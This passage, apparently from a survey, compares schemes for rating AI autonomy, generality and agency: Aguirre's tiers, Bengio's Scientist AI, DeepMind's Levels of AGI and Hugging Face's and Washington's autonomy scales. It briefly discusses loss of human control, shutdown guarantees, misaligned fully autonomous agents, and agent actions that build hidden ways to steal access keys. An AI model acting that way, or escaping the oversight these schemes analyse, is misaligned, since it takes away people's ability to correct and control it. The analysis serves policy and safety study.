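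The two systems pose different dangers. The trading program could disrupt a market before anyone noticed, but the harm would start in one place and a regulator would know where to look. The question-answering system does nothing by itself, but its users could apply its answers to almost anything, including crimes its developers never considered. The systems tie because autonomy and generality have equal weight. If autonomy counted double, the trading program would score 3 and the other system 2, and if generality counted double, the scores would be reversed.

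An auditor would need to ask different questions about these two systems, so the tier is less informative than the list of strong properties behind it. Giving both systems the same amount of scrutiny may be tolerable if the safety case then deals with each system's particular risks.

Aguirre himself makes one exception, writing that an expert virology system "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". Its only strong property is intelligence, so counting strong properties would put it in RT-1, where training has no requirements. A chess program that beats grandmasters has the same profile. The two systems differ in how much harm their knowledge could do, which none of the three properties measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension weights an environment by its importance for human life, but it wouldn't necessarily separate them either, because the virology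 system acts only through people.

Aguirre also proposes a liability rule that combines the properties differently. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if they weren't at fault. They could avoid this by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. His examples are a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, a self-driving car, and a capable general system that can hardly act independently. The rule doesn't need weights, because lacking any one property is enough to avoid strict liability. It resembles scoring a system's agency by its lowest dimension, which fits some of Chan and colleagues' examples.

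The liability rule and the tiers also define weakness differently. Under the liability rule, a system is weak if it falls below expert level at the tasks it is intended for, whereas the tiers are based on the tasks it does best. A narrow tax assistant that gives mediocre advice but beats every accountant at arithmetic could be weak under the liability rule and strong in intelligence under the tiers.

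### Tool AI

Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes it as AI that is "a controllable tool for human use", and distinguishes it by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. The least problematic tools have only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Tools with two are more widely useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects managing them to take major efforts. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, since both are dangerous but in different ways.

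A tool must avoid combining all three properties, and it must also be as controllable as its capabilities require. Because controllability isn't one of the three properties, a system's profile can't show by itself that it is a tool. For Aguirre, controllability means that people stay closely involved and keep the important decisions. Where a system does act alone, its developers should be able to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure. In the long run, he hopes for mathematical proofs of properties such as "a human can shut this down", which are currently feasible only for short programs.

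Tool AI can also consist of several systems working together. Aguirre suggests combining components that are each far from AGI, in a way that lets people follow what passes between them. The combined system could be general and highly capable. However, in his 2024 version he warns that networks connected this way might become superhuman together, and that a badly designed combination could have all the risks of a single giant network. An evaluator therefore has to score the whole system as well as its components.

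Aguirre also admits that the triple combination is hard to avoid, because pushing any one property very far tends to raise the others. He notes, for example, that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Developers may therefore need to make a narrow, autonomous system more general for it to do its job well.

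Aguirre's main worry is that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Under his criterion, a system that people can *easily* make autonomous already counts as strong in autonomy. Many general, expert systems that only answer questions might therefore belong in RT-3 rather than in RT-2 with the question-answering system above. Aguirre mentions that developers could keep such a system passive by training it to be poor at planning or by designing it to avoid questions about what to do.

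### Affordances and goals instead

A month before Aguirre's rewritten essay, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a different triad. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. Building on ideas from David Krueger and Max Tegmark, they describe three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree:

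- Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has none on their account.
- Goal-directedness is the drive to pursue goals, and the capacity to prefer one outcome to another.
- Intelligence covers acquiring knowledge, remembering it and reasoning with it.

Bengio and colleagues set a stricter test for goal-directedness than Chan and colleagues, who ask whether a system acts as if it had a quantifiable objective. Bengio and colleagues require the system to have a preference that the evidence doesn't settle. In their example, a classifier that learns to match the probabilities in its data has no goal, but one that artificially gives a category double weight does. Suppose 30 per cent of a certain kind of scan show a tumour. Standard training rewards a classifier for assigning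 high probability to the right answer, and its best report for these scans is 0.3. If tumours count double, the best report p maximises 0.6 × log(p) + 0.7 × log(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The data are the same, but somebody has decided that missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed by training it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people like. A scaffold can also give it goals by including them in its input at each step.

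Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of human control. This argument is closer to Aguirre's liability rule than to his tiers. They propose a "Scientist AI" that develops theories about the world and estimates the probability of answers to questions. It would have no goals, and its only action would be to report these estimates. Removing one pillar should be enough by their reasoning, but they restrict two as a precaution, and the system's intelligence could remain very high.

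The argument doesn't extend to misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon. The user would supply the goal and carry out the plan, so the system would need only knowledge. Aguirre's virology system is an exception for the same reason. Both triads are better suited to assessing the risk of losing control of a system than the risk of misuse.

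Bengio and colleagues don't have a separate dimension for generality. They treat narrowing a system as a way of limiting its intelligence, so a system that knows one subject extremely well and one that knows many subjects slightly could both count as limited on their intelligence pillar. Aguirre distinguishes these two cases.

Replacing autonomy with affordances and goal-directedness separates what a system can do from what it is trying to do. Aguirre would rate an unattended trading bot as strong in autonomy whether it managed $100 or $100 million. Bengio and colleagues could say that the bot managing $100 million has greater affordances. They can also distinguish between two chatbots that only answer questions, one that learned to please its users and one that learned to estimate probabilities accurately. Both might count as passive for Aguirre, but the first has an incentive to slant its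 answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who talk to it.

Human oversight is central to Aguirre's concept of autonomy but isn't explicit in any of the three pillars. Affordances could partly capture it, since a system that needs approval for every payment has fewer actions available. But an operator who only watches a system, ready to intervene, doesn't change its possible actions or goals.

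The two triads could classify the Scientist AI differently. Bengio and colleagues call it non-agentic, but they explain that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding the results back in. If that counts as an easy change, the Scientist AI is strong in autonomy by Aguirre's criterion. If it were also general and expert, it would belong in RT-3 alongside AGI. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, along with security measures and laws. Whether the system belonged in RT-2 or RT-3 would then depend on how hard those protections were to remove.

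## Performance, generality and autonomy in "Levels of AGI"

Aguirre counts autonomy among the three properties that make a system an AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) defines AGI by ability alone and grades autonomy on a separate scale. Its eight authors, all from Google DeepMind, posted the paper in November 2023, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

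Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier accounts of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system produces no economic value until somebody deploys it. They prefer to rate what a system could do, so a model kept in the laboratory for legal or ethical reasons can still count as AGI. They also disregard how a system works inside, so an AGI doesn't have to be conscious or think like a human.

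### Depth and breadth

The levels of AGI combine two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A system's generality is rated either narrow, if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

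| Performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of toxic comments | None yet |
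| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, the chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues date their assessment of language models to September 2023, and the 2025 revision keeps that date, so "none yet" is not a judgment of today's models. The revision renamed level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

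From level 2 upwards, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. Level 1, called Emerging, uses unskilled people for the comparison, so it covers a wide range of performance. It includes both a system that beats 30 per cent of professional translators and one that barely beats someone using a phrase book.

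A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall, but Competent Narrow AI for the tasks they did well. They suggest that developers publish this mix of levels with each model.

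The overall level depends on what "most" means. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and a model is Competent on 10 of them and Emerging on the rest. To count as a Competent AGI, the model must reach Competent on one more task if "most" means more than half, and on eight more if it means 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent. They leave open the exact figure, which tasks belong on the list, and whether any of them should be compulsory.

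Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results, and some people make money by selling prompts. They want benchmarks to approximate performance in use, which is hard to reconcile with their principle that a system can be rated on what it could do.

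### Six ways of sharing a task

Morris and colleagues think earlier scales of automation, including Sheridan and Verplank's, focus on how much control the designer gives the computer. The six levels of autonomy in "Levels of AGI" instead describe how a person and a system work together.

| Level of autonomy | Who does what | Examples | Likely with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | No AI | None new |
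| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Checking grammar, translating a sign | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising documents, generating code | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
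| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program, socialising with an AI personality | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing science, for example in protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
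| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Some of the examples are debatable. When a biologist gives AlphaFold a protein sequence and gets back a predicted shape, the AI has done one substantial job on request, which sounds more like consulting than driving the interaction.

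Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people could then possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt AI successfully at those levels. For example, they expect AI to work as a consultant once a narrow system is Expert, but think a general system may need only to be Emerging, because general systems are uneven. A model that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, and its user may need it only for that.

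A system's capability doesn't determine which level of autonomy people choose for it. Morris and colleagues imagine a time when cars that need no driver under any conditions are widely available. A learner would still need a car without automation for lessons and the driving test, some enthusiasts would want one for fun, and anyone might need one when extreme weather makes the sensors unreliable. Similarly, AGI's developers might decide not to deploy it autonomously, or might allow it more autonomy in some settings than in others.

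Choosing less autonomy can also avoid some risks, but risk doesn't simply rise with capability. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than Competent AGI but to displace more workers.

### One model at several levels

A level of autonomy describes an arrangement between a person and a system, so the same model can have several. A chess program is a consultant when a player asks it to analyse a finished game, and a collaborator when they train together. In the two deployments compared under Aguirre's scheme, the model is a consultant at the hospital, where a doctor approves each letter, and much closer to an agent at the shop, where it works unattended. Morris and colleagues rate capability by what a system could do, as Aguirre does, but they rate autonomy by how the system is used.

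"Levels of AGI" uses the word "agent" only for the highest level of its autonomy scale. Many of the 67 systems in the first AI Agent Index wait for instructions or ask for approval, and Morris and colleagues would classify most of these as consultants or collaborators. Even simple unattended trading programs acted on their own in 2023, but because the paper uses "agent" so narrowly, someone who reads that agents are "not yet unlocked" could conclude that no system did.

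People can use a system at a level of autonomy that its capability hasn't unlocked. Morris and colleagues predict when an arrangement will work well, but a company could still let an Emerging model manage its email without supervision. That arrangement would be fully autonomous and would probably go badly. Comparing the autonomy a system has in use with the level its capability supports could help an evaluator notice such cases, though Morris and colleagues don't propose this as a measure.

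Two features of level 5 are hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. The table links it only to general systems, but Morris and colleagues say that a fully self-driving car would be an Exceptional or Superhuman *narrow* AI. So either a narrow system can be fully autonomous within its job, or such a car isn't an agent. They also write that their definition of level 5 implies a system that acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people, yet they list misalignment as one of that level's risks. A system that ran unsupervised and pursued the wrong goal would be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense, but neither this definition nor any lower level describes it.

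Like Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the autonomy scale has a single dimension, running from human control to machine control. But Morris and colleagues accept the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that high automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure automates a great deal, while the photographer still controls the picture. On their scale the camera would be a tool, like a spell-checker, however much it automates.

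### Goals, impact and degrees of breadth

The scheme has no dimension for goals, planning or impact. AlphaGo plans ahead when it chooses a move, whereas AlphaFold only predicts a shape, yet AlphaFold is one level higher because the levels are based on how a system's results compare with human results. An assistant's level also doesn't depend on how much money it can spend unattended. Morris and colleagues recognise that the task, the setting and the user strongly affect risk, but they discuss these outside the levels. The omissions make sense in a scheme for tracking progress towards AGI, but they matter when somebody uses it to decide how agentic a system is.

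Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose own scale of generality is finer, call the two-value scale in "Levels of AGI" a valuable start but object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". For example, the Competent Narrow cell includes both a detector of toxic comments, which does one thing, and Siri, which sets alarms, sends messages and answers questions. A versatile household robot has no obvious place, because the general column, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top levels, covers only non-physical tasks.

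Some of the original authors have since looked for a more detailed description of breadth. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat generality as a "general intelligence floor", a baseline of ability that a model may far exceed in some areas. They call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are distributed very differently from people's. To measure this, they take the model's score on each task, subtract the human average, divide by the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) and cap extreme results.

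The worked example uses two tasks. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, while humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model was therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, since (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On a test of visual reasoning, it was 1.02 standard deviations below. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, which for two tasks is half the gap between them, or about 1.5. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning. Its index fell to 0.91 because visual reasoning had improved more.

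The index doesn't measure generality, because a model that was two standard deviations below average at everything would have an index of 0, as would one that was two above. The index also depends on the comparison groups. The mathematics scores came from people the authors describe as experts, while the visual reasoning scores came from a more general sample. The separate results are more informative than the index, and they include information that the narrow and general columns leave out.

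### Whether shared levels can be neutral

Morris and colleagues present their levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that such a language is less neutral than it seems. Intelligence, like health, is both a descriptive and an evaluative concept. Defining it requires deciding which behaviour counts as good, and people with different values can reasonably disagree about that.

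They find several such decisions in Levels of AGI. One is to leave physical tasks out of the requirements for AGI. They call this unexplained, since making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is no harder to test than writing an essay. The current text of Levels of AGI notes that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robotics lags behind, but these reasons of convention and convenience don't show that physical work matters less.

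Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the assumption that one set of levels can serve all three purposes. The best levels for assessing risk depend on which risks matter most, and someone worried about human extinction may want different levels from someone worried about harms that AI already causes. They also ask who would find a common standard useful. Shared measures help large institutions coordinate and justify decisions, and once organisations have built their work around a measure, they tend to take it for granted.

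Morris and colleagues cite SAE's driving levels as a model, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see them as a warning. The latter cite Hopkins and Schwanen, who argue that this apparently technical scale promotes a uniform, expert-led vision of transport in which automation is the future. A numbered path to AGI might have a similar effect. The autonomy levels are less open to this objection, because Morris and colleagues stress that people may prefer a low level, or no AI, for education, enjoyment or safety. But the autonomy levels also involve value judgments, such as treating a "decline of human exceptionalism" as a risk, which not everyone would do.

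Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want authors to state their value choices openly and to give the people most likely to be harmed by AI a say in them. They don't regard making such choices as a flaw. Their argument applies mainly to the choice of tasks and comparison groups. Once people have agreed on those, how much anyone values chess doesn't affect whether a program plays it better than 99 per cent of skilled players.

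The 2025 revision of Levels of AGI doesn't cite their paper but addresses some of the same concerns. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to include tasks with social or artistic value, and they want many disciplines and organisations to help design them. That would bring in more kinds of expert, but not necessarily the people affected. In their 2026 work on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues go further by offering three lists of abilities for different audiences. Cognitive abilities may suit researchers, practical skills may suit users, and the tasks people give to AI may suit policymakers. They come close to accepting that no single standard is best for every purpose.

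### The 2026 cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's next scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has no autonomy scale. It builds on *Levels of AGI*, and Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers. The new scheme still compares systems with people and focuses on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. Its summary of the earlier scheme mentions capability and generality but not autonomy.

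Ten cognitive faculties replace the narrow and general columns. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms, and the ten scores form its profile.

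The comparison group has changed from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which can greatly change a system's percentile. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 are skilled translators, and a system translates better than 25 of them and all 950 others. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled translators but the 97.5th percentile of the whole sample. The new framework scores faculties instead of occupations, so it wouldn't produce exactly this figure, but percentiles from the two schemes still aren't interchangeable.

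Burnell and colleagues also pay more attention to a system's weakest area. Morris and colleagues require a Competent AGI to reach the median on most tasks, while Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. They describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample. They avoid requiring it to beat the best person because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The Superhuman level in Morris and colleagues' scheme has the same problem.

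The framework is still a plan for measurement. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a hackathon on the website Kaggle to build the necessary evaluations.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the model may be hard to separate from them. A scaffold can therefore raise a score. They admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and that looking up historical dates online doesn't demonstrate a system's memory. The jaggedness example compares the model alone with unaided people, so its results could differ from those of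 a test that includes the system's tools.

Goals and planning, which were missing from Levels of AGI, now appear under executive functions. These include setting and maintaining goals, planning a sequence of actions, and suppressing a habitual response when it doesn't suit the goal. Tool use and computer control come under generation. The profile therefore shows more about a system's agenticness than the older grid did, but only about its abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, for other work, and they don't grade how much supervision it has. The hospital's letter-drafting system and the shop's unattended one would have the same cognitive profile if they had the same model and tools.

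## Scales that grade autonomy alone

Two schemes from 2025 grade only autonomy, but they define it differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face published in February, grades how much of a program's execution the model controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington published in June, grades how little a system involves its user.

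### Who controls the program

In ordinary software, developers decide in advance which path the program takes under which conditions, which functions it calls and when it stops. Mitchell and colleagues' levels, adapted from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues, rise as the model makes more of these decisions.

| Level | What the model controls | Code-style description | What people still control |
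|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How the functions work |
| Tool call | How functions run | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Which functions exist |
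| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it creates and runs new code | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing |

Suppose a shop uses a language model to deal with complaints. As a simple processor, the model only summarises each complaint for the staff. As a router, it sends the complaint to refunds or technical support. With a tool call, it picks the refund function and fills in the amount. (In the table, people choose the function at this level, but in the code the model does.) As a multi-step agent, it looks up the order, sends a replacement and decides when the case is closed. As a fully autonomous agent, it might write and run a new program that finds everyone else who bought from the same faulty batch.

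Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developers, but one can fall without the other. A simple processor could summarise complaints all night with no user present, while the user of a code-writing agent could read every program before it runs. The code-style descriptions capture only how much code the developers write.

The paper also defines the top level in two ways. In the table, a system reaches it by creating and executing new code. Elsewhere, the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". An assistant that answers arithmetic questions by writing one line of code and running it in a sealed environment meets the first definition but not the second. The difference matters because Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build systems at this level. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also oppose full autonomy in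 *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they mean AI that can develop its own objectives, which the arithmetic assistant cannot do.

### Whether risk rises with the level

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give up, the more risks arise. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, drew up a list of 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how higher levels of autonomy would affect each one. They expect more autonomy to worsen the risks to privacy, safety and security, and to increase both the benefits and the risks for efficiency.

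Their reasoning is clearest for accuracy. A mistake by the model can lead a tool-calling system to choose the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent it can also spoil later steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent and nobody checks, the task succeeds in 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, of attempts. If a person checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the success rate is 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 90 per cent.

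This supports the claim that giving up control is risky. But the difference comes from the checking, and a person can check code a model wrote as well as a function it chose. Mitchell and colleagues have a separate reason to worry about code. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may breach security in a way they didn't foresee.

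Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier literature and on reasoning about each value, and they don't measure harm at different levels of autonomy. They find "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents, although they expect assistance to users to increase with every level. They may think that partly autonomous systems already provide most of the benefit, but they don't show that the benefit levels off.

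The level also leaves out what a system's decisions affect, which is a more serious problem. A router that decides whether an emergency call gets an ambulance is at the second-lowest level, even though one wrong choice could kill someone. The table's definition puts a code-writing agent that draws charts in a sealed environment at the highest level, but its worst mistake may be a misleading chart.

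Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that risk and autonomy can vary separately. Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Some actions were high on both, such as building hidden ways to steal access keys (6.0 and 8.0), though Anthropic suspects that many of these were tests.

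These figures don't refute Mitchell and colleagues. Autonomy here means acting independently of explicit instructions, not controlling a program's flow. The data come from one company, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Customers may also allow more autonomy where mistakes do little harm. If so, risk and autonomy could look unrelated across tasks even though removing supervision from any one task would make it more dangerous.

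The evidence is therefore consistent with the narrower claim that raising a particular system's level raises its risk. But that claim is not enough to justify banning a whole level, because the ban would cover the chart-drawing agent and not the ambulance router.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them by describing how one agent would handle the same request at each level. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent has the same model, the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the same computer, which it shares with the user.

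| Level | User's role | How they handle the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, finds reports and downloads data. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user hands over the reading but keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work at any time. |
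| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work. It asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can request changes but can't take over. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent follows its own plan. It asks only for things like passwords, or for confirmation of the report format it has chosen. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts. The user can read a log of its activity, but the only control is an emergency off-switch. |

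L3 and L4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. At L3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at L4 it proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Feng and colleagues worry that users at L4 will approve things without thinking. That wouldn't change the level, which describes the system's design, as SAE's driving levels do.

The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. A low level therefore shows close involvement by either a person or another AI system. An agent could be at L1 because another AI system directs its every step, even if no human supervises either of them.

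Each role also combines several features, including who plans, when the agent asks for help and whether the user can take over. A product can mix features from different roles. A coding agent might ask for approval only before risky actions, as at L4, but let its user step in and rewrite its work at any time, as at L2.

Anthropic found a similar mixture among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped approving each action and instead watched for problems. This behaviour is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale, because dropping approvals moves a system towards L5, where the user can't intervene except by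 shutting it down.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues use the research example to argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The agent is equally capable at all five levels, and only its developers' choices differ. A less capable agent could also have high autonomy if its tasks were simple and well defined.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it can still have high autonomy if it runs in the background and processes large numbers of calculations unsupervised.

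Anthropic's data give this argument some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 (the median was about 45 seconds). The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. But users made much of the choice about autonomy here. Claude Code asks before each action by default, and users can turn that off. The developers of such a product decide only the range of possible levels and the starting point.

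Separating autonomy from capability also works better for strong agents than for weak ones. Developers can restrict a capable agent as much as they like, but removing the approval step from a weak agent would make it L5 without enabling it to finish a hard task alone.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at L5. If not, it tries again with a user who gives approvals, as at L4, then with one who also gives advice, as at L3, and so on. Its level is the one at which it first reaches the threshold.

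Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 per cent of the tasks alone, 85 per cent with approvals and 95 per cent with advice. A threshold of 60 per cent puts it at L5, 80 per cent at L4 and 90 per cent at L3. The agent's design is the same in each case, so the test seems to measure how much help the agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much involvement its developers built in.

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to use such evaluations to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. They don't treat a higher level as automatically more dangerous. For example, they consider the risks of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself similar to those of an L4 agent that can do so after a simple approval from its user.

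### High on one scale and low on the other

A statistics assistant might write a new program for each request, while its user plans the analysis, reads each program and decides whether to run it. Under the definition in Mitchell and colleagues' table, this assistant is a fully autonomous agent because the model creates the code that runs. Feng and colleagues' scale puts it at L1 because the user is an operator.

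A mail sorter that sends each incoming message to either sales or support runs all day, and people can only intervene by switching it off. Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a router, one level above the bottom of their scale. Feng and colleagues would class its user as an observer, which puts the sorter at L5. Their description of L5 also includes planning over long periods, but they are willing to call the calculator agent highly autonomous, and it plans no more than the mail sorter does.

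Adding an approval button to the mail sorter would lower its level on Feng and colleagues' scale without changing its level on Mitchell and colleagues'. If its model could instead write new sorting code, the sorter would rise to the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and stay at L5 on Feng and colleagues'.

### "Consultant" and "collaborator"

The six autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues also include a consultant, at level 2, and a collaborator, at level 3. Feng and colleagues put the collaborator at L2 and the consultant at L3 because their levels name the role of the user rather than the role of the AI.

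The label "consultant" implies that the AI has little autonomy if it describes the AI, but a lot if it describes the user, because a consultant gives advice while someone else runs the project. "Collaborator" implies nearly the same level of autonomy in both cases, because collaborators work as equals.

Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's, so anyone who reads that a system is "at the consultant level" needs to know which scheme the writer had in mind. When a manager asks a chatbot to summarise a market report, the chatbot is a consultant in Morris and colleagues' scheme, and the manager is an operator in Feng and colleagues'. If an agent plans and writes a whole market study and asks the manager which competitors matter, the manager is the consultant in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Morris and colleagues would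 probably call that agent an "expert", their level 4, because it drives the work while a human guides it.

Levels on one autonomy scale don't convert reliably to levels on another. For their index of agents, Staufer and colleagues require Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy (A.3), where a system does most tasks independently but needs its principal's input for critical decisions. They equate this with L2 on Feng's scale. Going by the wording alone, L3 looks closer, because at that level the agent does most of the work and consults its user. Feng co-wrote both the index and the scale, so the index is unlikely to have misread the scale, but another evaluator could easily convert the levels differently.

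### What later schemes added

With a single dimension, any two systems either tie or one ranks higher, so evaluators don't have to weigh one property against another. They can also find much of the evidence in one place, either the program's code (Mitchell and colleagues) or the way the system involves its user (Feng and colleagues). But a system's autonomy level doesn't show what the system can do or how much damage it could cause. Several later authors started from Feng and colleagues' levels and added this information.

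Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, score agency on a five-level scale, separate from autonomy. The lowest level is a model that only works on text someone gives it, and the highest is an agent that can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings. They describe a "Supertool", which updates records or sends formal notices when a human triggers each step, and an "Autonomous Monitor", which scans new legislation unattended and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. On autonomy alone, the monitor ranks far above the Supertool, although a mistake by the Supertool could be much harder to reverse. Safin and Balta think developers should set the two levels together, giving an agent less power to change things when people have fewer chances to correct it.

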